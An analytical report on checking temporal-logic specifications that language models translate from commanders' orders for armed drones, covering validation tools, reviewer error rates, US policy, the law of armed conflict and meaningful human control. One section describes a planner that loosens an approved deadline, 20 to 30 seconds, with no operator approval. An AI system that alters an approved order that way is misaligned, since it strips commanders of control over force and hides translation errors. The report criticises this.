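On a set of robot instructions without ambiguous sentences, 96.4% of the final formulas were correct, compared with an average of 93.4% when the same models translated each sentence once. On a second set, the figures were 100% and 97.4%. Errors fell by nearly half on the first set and to zero on the second.

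The ambiguous sentences give a stronger reason to ask a person. One instruction is for a robot to go first to one place, then to another and stay there, which leaves open whether it may pass through the second place beforehand. With such sentences included, accuracy on the second set was only 75.8%, slightly below the 76.5% for translating once. The person who gave the order can explain what they meant, which a judge that sees only the sentence has to guess.

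NeuroSTAR's judges are all language models, so its results do not show how well commanders would answer. The LTL studies are somewhat encouraging, because every group made fewer errors in trace matching than in the other tasks. Those participants compared traces with formulas, and comparing traces with one's own intention may be easier. The software also chooses the traces, which avoids a problem in the experiment where people drew their own example routes and often drew only good ones. But nobody appears to have tried such questions on officers.

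A commander might have to answer too many questions. For short robot instructions, the generators agreed on the meaning 86.7% of the time, so there would usually be nothing to ask. For sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, they agreed only 25% of the time. Saha and colleagues allowed up to ten traces from each difference automaton for these laws, so four candidates could produce as many as 80 traces to judge in one round. Rules of engagement probably resemble the driving code more than the robot instructions, and a commander would need a much shorter list of traces.

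Distinguishing traces also cannot reveal an error that all the candidates share. Neither (¬r) U a nor (¬r) W a forbids a release after the authorisation has lapsed, so {a} { } {r} would not be a distinguishing trace unless another candidate, such as G(r → a), ruled it out. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because their models were much more often right together than wrong together. One possible remedy is to add candidates using the rewrite rules that the LTL Tutor uses to generate wrong answers.

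The driving laws had no reference formulas, so the researchers checked each result with one short trace that the formula forbade. For 89 of 106 formulas (84%), most human reviewers agreed that the trace broke the law. Their agreement shows that the formula forbids at least one thing it should, but it can still permit many other violations. For a weapon, the approver should also see the worst behaviour that the formula allows.

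### Showing the planned route

A picture of the route is the easiest kind of trace to judge. In *VernaCopter* (van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model translates a request in everyday language into STL, a planner finds a path, and the user watches a simulated drone fly the path before accepting or rejecting it. The user doesn't need to know STL and can ask the model to explain the specification.

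A plotted route shows only one of the routes that the formula allows. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) instructed a drone to reach a goal and, "along the way", to visit one of two intermediate targets. The resulting formula requires the drone to visit the goal and one of the intermediate targets, but allows it to do so in either order. The plotted route visits an intermediate target first, so nobody looking at it would suspect that the formula doesn't require that order.

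The omission does no harm if the drone flies exactly the route in the picture, but if it has to replan after take-off, the planner may choose a route that goes to the goal first. Approving a picture is therefore a reasonable way to check a fixed plan, but a poor way to check a formula that will produce more plans during the mission.

### Turning the formula back into English

Another approach shows the approver how the software translated the words. nl2spec, an interactive translator that Cosler, Hahn and colleagues presented in 2023, pairs phrases from the original sentence with parts of the formula. The user can correct, delete or add a pair, and the software then translates the sentence again.

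This should help users catch a phrase that the translator has overlooked or linked to the wrong proposition, but it helps less with errors in how the pieces are combined. For "Hold fire until authorised, then return to base", the pairs might be (¬r) U a for the first part and F h for the second. Both look right, but joining them with "and" gives the mistaken formula that a drone can satisfy by starting at its base. A missing "always" is also hard to spot, because an order such as "Do not fire with civilians in view" has no word that corresponds to G. The user still has to read pieces of formula, even if they are short.

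In back-translation, a language model that sees only the formula describes it in English, and somebody compares the description with the order without reading any notation. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second language model for the comparison, scoring the match on logical structure, time operators, time limits and overall meaning.

In one example, the instruction was that if a first condition holds, a second must "always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The translator applied the time limit to the whole rule instead of counting it from when the first condition became true. The back-translation exposed the mistake because it began "Between 3 and 12 time units from now", and the judge gave it 40 out of 100 for time limits.

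Back-translation can also repeat an ambiguity in the original order. Another instruction in the paper has the form "if at some time p, never q". For the drone, this becomes "If at some time civilians are seen, never release". The paper's formula becomes F c → G ¬r, and its back-translation becomes "If eventually civilians are seen, then from now on the drone never releases." A commander could take "from now on" to mean from the start of the mission or from the moment civilians are seen. The formula has the first meaning, so it forbids {r} {c} { }, in which the drone releases before any civilians are seen. A commander who meant "Once civilians are seen, never release again" would probably accept the English and approve the wrong rule.

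The word "until" causes the same problem. A back-translator could describe both (¬r) U a and (¬r) W a as "The drone does not release a weapon until it has authorisation", and the approver would see the original order again. A careful back-translator would also state what happens if authorisation never comes.

Back-translation was better than chance as an automatic test, but not reliable. Given one wrong and one right translation, the wrong one got the more suspicious score about 63% of the time in STL and 69% in LTL, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the difficulty is that the benchmark contains 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas.

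### Contradictions and rules that do nothing

Software can find some faults without knowing what the commander wants. A formula is contradictory if its automaton accepts no trace, and trivial if every trace satisfies it. Suppose the order is "Once you start transmitting, never stop", written G(t → G t). An author who confuses "always" with "eventually" might write F(t → G t), which every trace satisfies. If the drone is ever silent, t is false at that moment, so the implication is true. If the drone is never silent, G t is true, so the implication is true again. An automatic check would immediately report that the formula is trivial.

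The software can detect other faults only if it has a map. The formulas for "Never enter the zone" and "Photograph the bridge from directly overhead" are compatible, because entering the zone and photographing the bridge are independent propositions in them. But if the bridge is inside the zone, no route can satisfy both.

A rule can also hold trivially for one particular plan. If no civilians ever come into view in the mission model, the plan satisfies G(c → ¬r) whatever the drone does with its weapon. Software can detect this by replacing ¬r with "false" and checking whether the plan still passes. The warning may be harmless, but it could also mean that somebody has linked c to the wrong sensor.

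These checks take little effort and are worth running. One of NeuroSTAR's 107 final formulas for the driving laws was trivially true, and Saha and colleagues also removed trivial formulas from the reference answers of existing benchmarks. But F ¬z, the mistaken version of "Never enter the zone", passes both checks because some traces satisfy it and others do not.

An approver must also understand what a check found. A model checker usually reports a fault as a list of variables and their values at each step, which can be hard to interpret. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues tested a clearer format on engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch. Their software names the components involved, states the conflicting requirements in structured English and highlights the steps and values that matter.

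In an initial survey, 41 automotive engineers reported difficulty with formal notation and with finding inconsistent specifications, but most thought formal verification could make systems safer. In a separate experiment, 13 engineers familiar with formal methods gave their views on the raw output and then on the explanation. They understood the inconsistencies well with the explanation, and most said it was better and quicker to understand than the raw output.

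This is useful evidence that presentation matters, but it is limited. The experiment had no control group, so practice may account for some of the improvement, and much of the comparison rests on the engineers' opinions. The task was also verification, in which the software checked whether the requirements for a system's parts together satisfied the requirement for the whole. A similar check could test whether the rules for individual drones together satisfy the rule for a swarm. Kaleeswaran and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise that the overall requirement was wrong.

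### Translators that decline to answer

A translator could also withhold doubtful formulas. SCP-NL2TL (Wang and colleagues, August 2026) adds this option to an existing translator. It combines the back-translation score with a measure of how often five repeated translations agree in meaning. It accepts the formula or abstains depending on a threshold, which the researchers set in advance using translations known to be right or wrong.

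Neither signal is enough on its own. On the STL sentences, 77.8% of translations were wrong when the repeats disagreed, so disagreement is a good warning, but 37.5% were wrong even when the repeats agreed.

If the user sets a limit of 10%, the system mathematically guarantees that, on average, at most 10% of all orders will lead to a wrong formula that it accepts. The share of accepted formulas that are wrong can be higher than 10%. With this limit, the system accepted 34.7% of the STL sentences. At that rate, a commander who gave 100 orders would receive about 35 formulas, and up to ten of those, or 29%, could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

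A system can also meet the guarantee by accepting no translations. The translator (GPT-5.2, an older model) made errors on the LTL sentences at least half the time, and the system abstained on every one of those sentences when the researchers set a 10% limit for the whole collection.

The guarantee also requires new orders to resemble those used to set the threshold. When Wang and colleagues set it on the most complex STL sentences and tested it on medium-complexity ones, the method accepted a wrong formula for 15.1% of all inputs, despite the 10% limit. A filter for unusual instructions made no difference here, although it helped in several other cases. An armed force would need a large set of its own orders, each paired with a correct formula. Wang and colleagues used 200 examples for each level of complexity. Any mistake in the formulas would distort the threshold.

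### Language models as checkers

NeuroSTAR and SCP-NL2TL both rely on language models to compare behaviour or descriptions with an order. Wording the order more carefully may not make these comparisons more reliable. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) asked several models whether a sequence of events obeyed a temporal rule. They tested seven types of rule, each given in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula. No format reliably improved accuracy across models and rules.

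One of the informal rules was that whenever a square appears, a fox should not appear "until a circle appears". The precise version added that the circle must eventually appear, because the formula used strong until. The informal rule therefore left out information the models needed, but including it did not reliably solve the problem.

The models were of the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 generation, so current ones may do better. In related tests, accuracy fell when the relevant events were further apart or when the models had to check more rules at once. The strongest models did well on a simple rule, but their accuracy fell in the same way on a complicated one.

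Alamdari and colleagues recommend using a language model to identify what happened at each step and an ordinary program to apply the formula to the result. Small models used this way did at least as well as large models that judged the whole log by themselves. NeuroSTAR partly follows this approach, since automata find the disagreements and the language model is given only short traces. However, one of the two models that write its candidate formulas also judges the traces. In SCP-NL2TL's STL and LTL tests, GPT-5.2 translated the orders into formulas and also translated the formulas back. If a model misinterprets "until", it may make the same mistake in both roles.

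### When software changes the specification

Even if the approver checks the specification perfectly, the software may alter it afterwards. The drone planner by Ping and colleagues does this when no route can satisfy the formula. It finds a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold and traces them back to parts of the formula. For each conflict, a language model then decides whether to loosen the timing or some other condition, such as the size of a target area. The planner calculates how large the change must be and produces a new formula.

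In the paper's example, a drone was ordered to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 20 seconds. The obstacle made the deadline impossible to meet, so the software extended it to 30 seconds and planned a route. The paper describes this repair as automatic and mentions no step in which the operator approves the new deadline, so an operator who had approved "within 20 seconds" would have a drone following a different order.

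The planner sensibly never relaxes obstacle avoidance or no-fly zones, but somebody has to decide which other rules should get the same protection. Suppose a commander allows a weapon release only within 20 seconds of a positive identification. If the software treats that limit as an ordinary task deadline, a repair could let the drone fire on an identification that is 30 seconds old.

Automatic repair can also hide errors, because a failure to find a plan is one of the few visible signs that a formula is wrong. Ping and colleagues acknowledge that a conflict may come from a mistranslation. Software that loosens the formula until a plan exists may leave that error in place. It would be safer for the software to stop and ask the commander a question they can answer without reading the formula, such as "The drone cannot arrive within 20 seconds. Is 30 acceptable?"

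### How many wrong formulas get past a reviewer

Researchers who knew LTL got 28% of their formulas wrong, and participants in the second Lincoln Laboratory experiment misjudged 35% of specifications. As a rough estimate, if a reviewer misses 35% of wrong formulas, 9.8 of every 100 formulas written will be wrong and still pass review (28 × 0.35). A second reviewer who makes independent mistakes at the same rate reduces this to 3.4.

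The reviewer would also reject some correct formulas. If the 35% error rate applies to these too, the reviewer would approve about 47 of the 72 correct formulas along with the 9.8 wrong ones, so about one approved formula in six would be wrong.

People who share a misconception do not make independent mistakes. Suppose half of the 28 wrong formulas come from a misconception that the author and both reviewers share, such as reading U as W, and that nobody with the misconception notices the error. Those 14 formulas all pass both reviews. The first reviewer misses 35% of the other 14, and the second misses 35% of those the first missed.

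| Wrong formulas approved, out of 100 written | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| Half of the errors come from a shared misconception | 18.9 | 15.7 |

The second reviewer removes 65% of the remaining errors in the first case but only 17% in the second. Adding reviewers with the same training may therefore remove far fewer errors than changing what they review, for example by asking one reviewer about distinguishing traces instead of the formula.

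These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 28% comes from writing LTL and the 35% from judging STL. The 35% also combines errors on valid and invalid specifications, so a real reviewer could miss a larger or smaller share of wrong formulas. The assumption that half of the errors come from a shared misconception is invented.

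## What law and policy ask a commander to understand

Reviewers will miss some wrong formulas, so it matters what an approver has a duty to understand before a mission starts. US policy and the law of armed conflict both set standards, diplomats have discussed new ones for more than a decade, and philosophers have proposed their own. None of these standards mentions temporal logic, so how they apply to a formula such as (¬r) W a depends on what they require a person to understand.

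The required understanding could be of the specification, meaning the courses of events that the formula allows and forbids, or of its effects, meaning what is likely to happen to whom, where and when. Without reading the formula, a commander can foresee that sending a drone over an empty firing range for ten minutes will hurt nobody. Over a crowded town, even an engineer who reads the formula perfectly cannot foresee its effects without also knowing how often the sensors miss people.

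### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "appropriate" is a "flexible term" with no single level that fits every case. Human judgment covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

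Even officers who work in the field have misread this policy. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, describes a US colonel working on defences against drones. He believed that a human had to authorise an engagement at some point, which the directive does not require.

The phrase about human judgment does not specify what anyone must understand. Other provisions are more definite.

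| Provision | Who has to understand | What they have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Training and doctrine | Operators and commanders | The "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Interfaces | Trained operators | Which actions are theirs and which are the system's, the system's current status, and how to switch functions on and off |
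| Principles for AI | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, development processes and operational methods, to an "appropriate" degree |

Of these provisions, only the one on training mentions commanders. Its term "functioning" could well include the logic that governs the drone. A course might cover the weak until operator and the last moment of a finite mission, or only show officers how the drone behaves in exercises. Either course could meet the requirement, because the directive sets no test of what commanders have learned.

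The training duty also concerns a type of weapon rather than a particular mission, and nobody has to confirm that a commander understood the formula for a particular flight. The armed services have to write the training and review it from time to time. For weapons that need senior review, three senior officials check before fielding that the training is available and in use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this check for urgent military need.

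Testing has the same gap. The Department of Defense requires weapons to complete engagements within limits on time, place and other conditions, "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and to stop or get further input from the operator if they cannot. This requirement is close to validation, but the senior reviews take place before development and before fielding, and someone writes each mission's formula later. A weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

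One testing rule might apply to new formulas. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the Pentagon's head of testing can order more tests for each new or revised "operating state", which the directive defines as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. The states "waiting" and "authorised" in the automaton for (¬r) W a fit that definition. But the drafters were probably thinking of software updates, and retesting the drone for every new formula would be impractical.

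### Which missions the directive covers

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It clearly covers onboard software that decides when an armed drone releases a weapon, but it may not cover software on a staff officer's laptop that turns an order into a plan, even if the plan determines when the drone fires.

The directive also treats weapons differently according to who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and it needs no senior review. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own once activated. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, except for some defensive and non-lethal uses.

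The drone in the running example looks semi-autonomous if the proposition a means that a person has chosen this target, but it is autonomous if a opens a period in which the drone chooses its own targets. The formula (¬r) W a is the same in both cases. Once a holds, the formula's permission never lapses, so if the planner can choose targets, a drone that its commander regards as semi-autonomous could go on to attack targets that no person selected.

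### Is the 2023 version still in force?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that (DefenseScoop, 2026). The update was due by 3 September and was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for revising the directive's definitions. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide, though it may no longer be current.

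The memorandum seems to add no duty to understand a weapon. According to the summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it makes commanders at every level personally accountable for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance.

Some proposed changes would matter more for mission specifications. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. One analyst calls this a "big change" in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Somebody writes the formula during planning, so the directive would then cover that step.

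Other proposals stay closer to the existing wording. A U.S. Senate committee's bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A separate House bill, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility".

### Foreseeing effects under the law of armed conflict

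The most relevant international rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective, and to take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack that "may be expected to cause" excessive civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend one if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The US has not ratified the protocol but accepts that its forces have to take feasible precautions.

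What a commander "expected" depends on more than what the commander actually thought. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the standard of a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position who makes reasonable use of the information available. A commander who misreads a formula and is surprised by the result may therefore still have breached the rule.

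The standard may also become stricter as tools improve. If software can show within a minute that a formula allows a weapon release after authorisation has lapsed, running that software is arguably a feasible precaution. The duty to suspend an attack requires either a person who can intervene during the flight or a clause in the formula that stops the attack when circumstances change.

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers have to foresee how the weapon will behave, which is difficult if its behaviour depends on formulas that nobody has written yet. The duty to review falls on the state, not on the commander who later uses the weapon.

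Command responsibility makes commanders answerable for crimes by people under their control. The Rome Statute, which the US has not joined, is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It makes military commanders liable if they knew or "should have known" about such crimes and failed to take reasonable measures. A drone cannot commit a crime, so this rule applies to a drone's actions only if the people who used it committed one.

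The statute sets a higher standard for convicting commanders over attacks they order themselves. To be guilty of launching a disproportionate attack, a commander must know that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who honestly misread the formula would probably lack that knowledge. A commander who seriously misunderstood the formula could therefore breach the duty to take precautions yet avoid conviction for this crime.

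### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, published its position on autonomous weapons in 2021. The ICRC starts by observing that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

The ICRC recommends banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people. For all others, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also says people should supervise these weapons and be able to intervene or switch them off in time.

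The ban on unpredictable weapons concerns effects, so officers who could predict a drone's behaviour from long experience in exercises might meet the standard without knowing any LTL. Explaining effects is more demanding than predicting them. If a drone fires after headquarters has withdrawn its authorisation, the investigation will probably need somebody who can read the formula. The ICRC does not specify how much understanding is enough or who must have it. Its limits on area and duration would help a commander however much is required, because they are easy to write as formulas and leave fewer effects to foresee.

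### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. In 2023 its group of experts agreed that states need control over these weapons to comply with international law. It listed measures states should take when necessary, such as limiting targets, duration and area, and giving operators "appropriate training and instructions". It did not define what operators should understand after training. Working drafts in 2025 used the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

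The convention's review conference, which was supposed to decide what would follow, ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, describes a weaker mandate under which countries will "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. The outcome gives commanders no new duty, and the earliest text that might create one is probably about two years away.

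More than 100 states had pushed for a new law, arguing that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Many treaty supporters favour the ICRC's approach, which would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict or control and limit the rest. Such a treaty would probably include some duty to foresee effects.

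Stanciuc blames Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the diluted agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the US and Russia. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, also lists Israel among the opponents of a binding treaty. Russia and the US have long argued that existing law is adequate.

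CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, notes that the US has also made its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", central to its position at the talks. *Human Responsibility Retained*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, says the phrase means in practice that commanders must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. On that reading, the US standard would include a duty to understand, but the reading goes beyond the phrase itself, and other states could not hold the US to it. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, called the directive an "inadequate response" to the concerns that autonomous weapons raise.

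### Tracking and tracing

Many states and campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), proposing two conditions that they call tracking and tracing. Neither condition requires a person to operate the weapon when it fires.

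Their account builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions if the actions come from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Drunk drivers may be unable to respond to reasons when they crash, but their responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink and drive.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If civilians in view are a reason not to fire, the drone must behave differently when civilians are in view. The running example's two standing orders do not ensure this, but adding G(c → ¬r) does, provided that c is accurate. Tracking is a condition on the system's behaviour, so a drone could meet it even if its commander had never seen the formula. The condition would be harder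 to meet when the relevant reason is one that a formula rarely contains, such as the purpose of the mission.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

Dividing the work of a mission makes the tracing condition hard to satisfy. An engineer may know exactly what (¬r) W a allows but regard the attack as somebody else's responsibility. The commander may accept full responsibility without knowing that the permission never lapses. Tracing requires one person to have both the knowledge and the responsibility, but that person need not be the commander. An engineer who knew the mission well and accepted responsibility for its effects could satisfy the condition.

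### Specification, effects or neither

The table sorts the standards by what a person has to understand.

| Standard | What it requires people to understand | Who has to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, training and AI principles | How the system works, which arguably includes the specification | Operators, commanders and "relevant personnel" |
| Precautions in attack | Effects | Those who plan or decide on the attack |
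| Weapons review | Effects of using the weapon | The state |
| Command responsibility | Crimes by subordinates | The commander |
| ICRC position | Effects | Not specified |
| Tracing | Capabilities, effects and one's own responsibility | At least one person in design or use |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Silent | – |
| Tracking | Silent, since it concerns the system's behaviour | – |
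| UN mandate of November 2026 | Silent | – |

No standard expressly requires anyone to understand a particular mission's specification. The directive comes closest, but its training rule may require only general knowledge of the weapon, and its AI principles may apply only to technical staff.

The standards that concern effects can still indirectly require knowledge of the formula. A commander can foresee the effects over the empty firing range from the map and the time limit. But if a drone may search a town for two hours and choose when to fire, its effects depend largely on which weapon releases the formula allows, so the commander needs a reliable account of those releases, whatever its source.

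## Whether control over force can rest on a misunderstood specification

A sceptic would doubt that commanders can get such an account. If neither the commander nor the specialist reliably understands the formula, approving it may not put anyone in control of the weapon. Nobody appears to have published this argument in full about temporal logic, but writers on autonomous weapons defend or attack most of its parts. Reconstructed in steps, it goes as follows:

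1. A commander controls force only if what the system may do matches what the commander meant to allow.
2. Where a specification fixes what the system may do, the match depends on what the specification allows.
3. Somebody must be able to tell whether the specification allows what the commander meant, and only a person who understands it can tell.
4. Commanders, and often experts, cannot reliably tell.

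Therefore, control over force cannot rest on the specification.

### Premise 1: control and intention

Many accounts of control refer to the commander's intention. According to *Command Responsibility* (2021), the US delegation to the UN talks argued that machines should "help effectuate the intention of commanders". The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) describes meaningful human control as using whatever human or technical measures are necessary to keep an operation within the commander's intent, the law and ethics.

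The philosopher Nathan Wood, however, separates control over a weapon from control over its results. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), he argues that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but uses that control negligently. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building, knowing that civilians might be inside, controls the grenade even if it kills one of them. By this reasoning, a commander whose drone fires at the wrong moment had control but used it badly.

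But the soldier knows that a grenade scatters fragments. A commander who thinks (¬r) W a requires a current authorisation does not know that the drone may fire after headquarters has withdrawn authorisation. Wood also says that "competence is key", meaning that people control a weapon only if they can reasonably foresee what it will do and know how to limit it. By that test, the commander may control most of the mission but does not control a release that comes after the withdrawal.

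Premise 1 is still too strong if it requires an exact match, because almost any formula allows some events that the commander never considered. A more defensible version requires only that the formula not allow the drone to do anything serious that the commander would have forbidden.

### Premise 2: what the formula does not decide

Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". This supports premise 2, but a formula is only one limit on a drone. Wood points out that a weapon with a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Commanders can also choose where and when to use a weapon. If an anti-tank weapon cannot distinguish tanks from bulldozers, they can keep it away from building sites, or use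 it at night when farmers and builders are at home.

Limits like these make some errors in a formula harmless. The mistaken version of "Release exactly once", F(r ∧ X G ¬r), allows several releases, but a drone carrying one missile can release only one. The drone could still fire that missile too early or at the wrong building.

An operator who can abort the attack is another safeguard, though a weak one. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns that operators get tired or overloaded and tend to defer to the machine. An operator who shares the commander's misreading may also see no reason to abort.

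Wood defends autonomous weapons using Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks control requires people only in the policy loop. When software synthesises a drone's plan from a formula, writing and approving the formula are a large part of the policy loop. Wood's defence therefore makes it more important that somebody knows what the formula allows.

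### Premise 3: trusting a weapon without reading its software

Commanders already use missiles whose software they have never read. Just Security argues that they do not need to code, just as they do not need to know the physics of bullets and bombs, because specialists can tell them what matters. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites researcher Heather Roff's similar observation that people can trust a machine without knowing in detail how it works. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) questions whether the operators of ordinary crewed weapons have as much control as people assume.

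Reliabilism, which Devitt (2021) discusses in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, offers a philosophical basis for this kind of trust. On this view, a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer does not know why the process is reliable. Most people who read a thermometer could not explain how it works, but they can still learn the temperature from it.

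A missile runs the same software in battle as it did on the test range, but someone writes a new specification for each mission. Thousands of successful flights may show that the planning software follows its formulas, but they cannot show that a newly written formula is right.

A closer comparison is the target data that a crew loads into a guided bomb. In 1999, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for their intended target, an error that more thorough testing of the bombs would not have prevented. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes this as an attack that should have involved relatively little uncertainty, since the intended target was known and did not move.

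Armed forces could instead test the process that produces the formulas. Suppose a unit translates 1,000 past orders and specialists check every result. The error rate is evidence of how likely the next formula is to be wrong, if the next order resembles the earlier ones. The unit could also keep a library of forbidden traces and use software to check whether each new formula allows any of them. If the library included a trace in which release follows the withdrawal of authorisation, the check would show that (¬r) W a allows it.

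These methods show that the second half of premise 3 is too strong, because people can have good reason to trust a formula they do not understand. The first half still holds, because somebody has to decide which traces belong in the library, and the tests will miss any situation that nobody thought to include.

Writers also disagree about how much the approving commander should know. In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document that sets out what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact. Devitt models it on advance care directives, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse. It is probably the closest published proposal to approving a mission specification. Devitt would require the commander who signs the directive to know the system intimately, including its logic and the conditions under which it halts. Lawyers,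 engineers and simulation experts would help prepare the directive, and more senior commanders could rely on a summary.

Just Security requires only a thorough understanding of the weapon's risks. Specialists can describe the risks of a tested bomb without explaining its software. But one risk of a new formula is that it permits something nobody intended, and a specialist has to find that problem before anyone can brief the commander about it.

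Devitt cites extensive evidence that the medical precedent, advance care directives, has no clear link to the outcomes that matter, because clinical conditions change quickly and patients and doctors struggle to discuss every possibility in enough depth. But she suggests machines may be easier to plan for than patients because people can restrict what machines do.

### Premise 4: would trained commanders do better?

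One objection to premise 4 is that the Lincoln Laboratory experiments did not test commanders, who might do better with longer training. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their results directly to people who validate real robots.

Better tools might also help. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, to avoid the bias towards approving whatever is on screen. Hurley and colleagues suggest using STL's measure of the margin by which a route satisfies a formula. Software could then show reviewers the routes that barely comply. For G[0,600] (d > 500), it might show a drone passing 501 metres from the no-strike zone, and the commander could say whether that is too close.

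None of this shows that commanders can validate formulas reliably. Armed forces require pilots to show they can fly, and it seems reasonable to ask for similar evidence from people who approve specifications for weapons. Siu and colleagues doubt that any sizeable group of robot users yet has experience with formal specifications.

But premise 4 is too general. In the study of carmakers' structured English, nearly everyone understood sentences of the form "it is always the case that R holds". G ¬z has the same simple structure, and a commander could probably learn to read it in a few minutes. The evidence for premise 4 mainly concerns formulas with several operators, or sets of conditions whose combined effect is hard to predict.

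### The conclusion: compared with what?

Even if people often misunderstand specifications, the alternatives may be worse. Commanders have always relied on plain orders, and officers often misjudge what their commander wants. In 1994, two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after a controller on a radar plane did not share information with the colleague who was talking to the fighters. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that one government investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

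People can, however, question an order or abandon a plan. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that as machines become more autonomous, humans will move from controlling them to commanding them. They add that some principles of mission command, the practice of leaving the method to subordinates, suit machines only in certain contexts. Devitt notes that an autonomous system cannot change its mind or depart from its authorised actions. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces. A mission specification can be just as rigid, and a drone has no officer on board to overrule it.

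On the other hand, software can check whether a formula allows unwanted behaviour before the mission starts, whereas nobody can check all the ways a captain might interpret an order.

Another option is a learned controller, such as a neural network trained to choose the drone's actions. This avoids the risk of misreading a mission formula, but leaves no formula to check. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that systems that keep learning after deployment make advance legal reviews meaningless. A formula stays the same after approval unless somebody lets the software repair it, and investigators can later compare it with the drone's log. Errors in a formula are therefore easier to find and correct than errors in a learned controller, although the mathematical guarantee may make people trust the formula too much.

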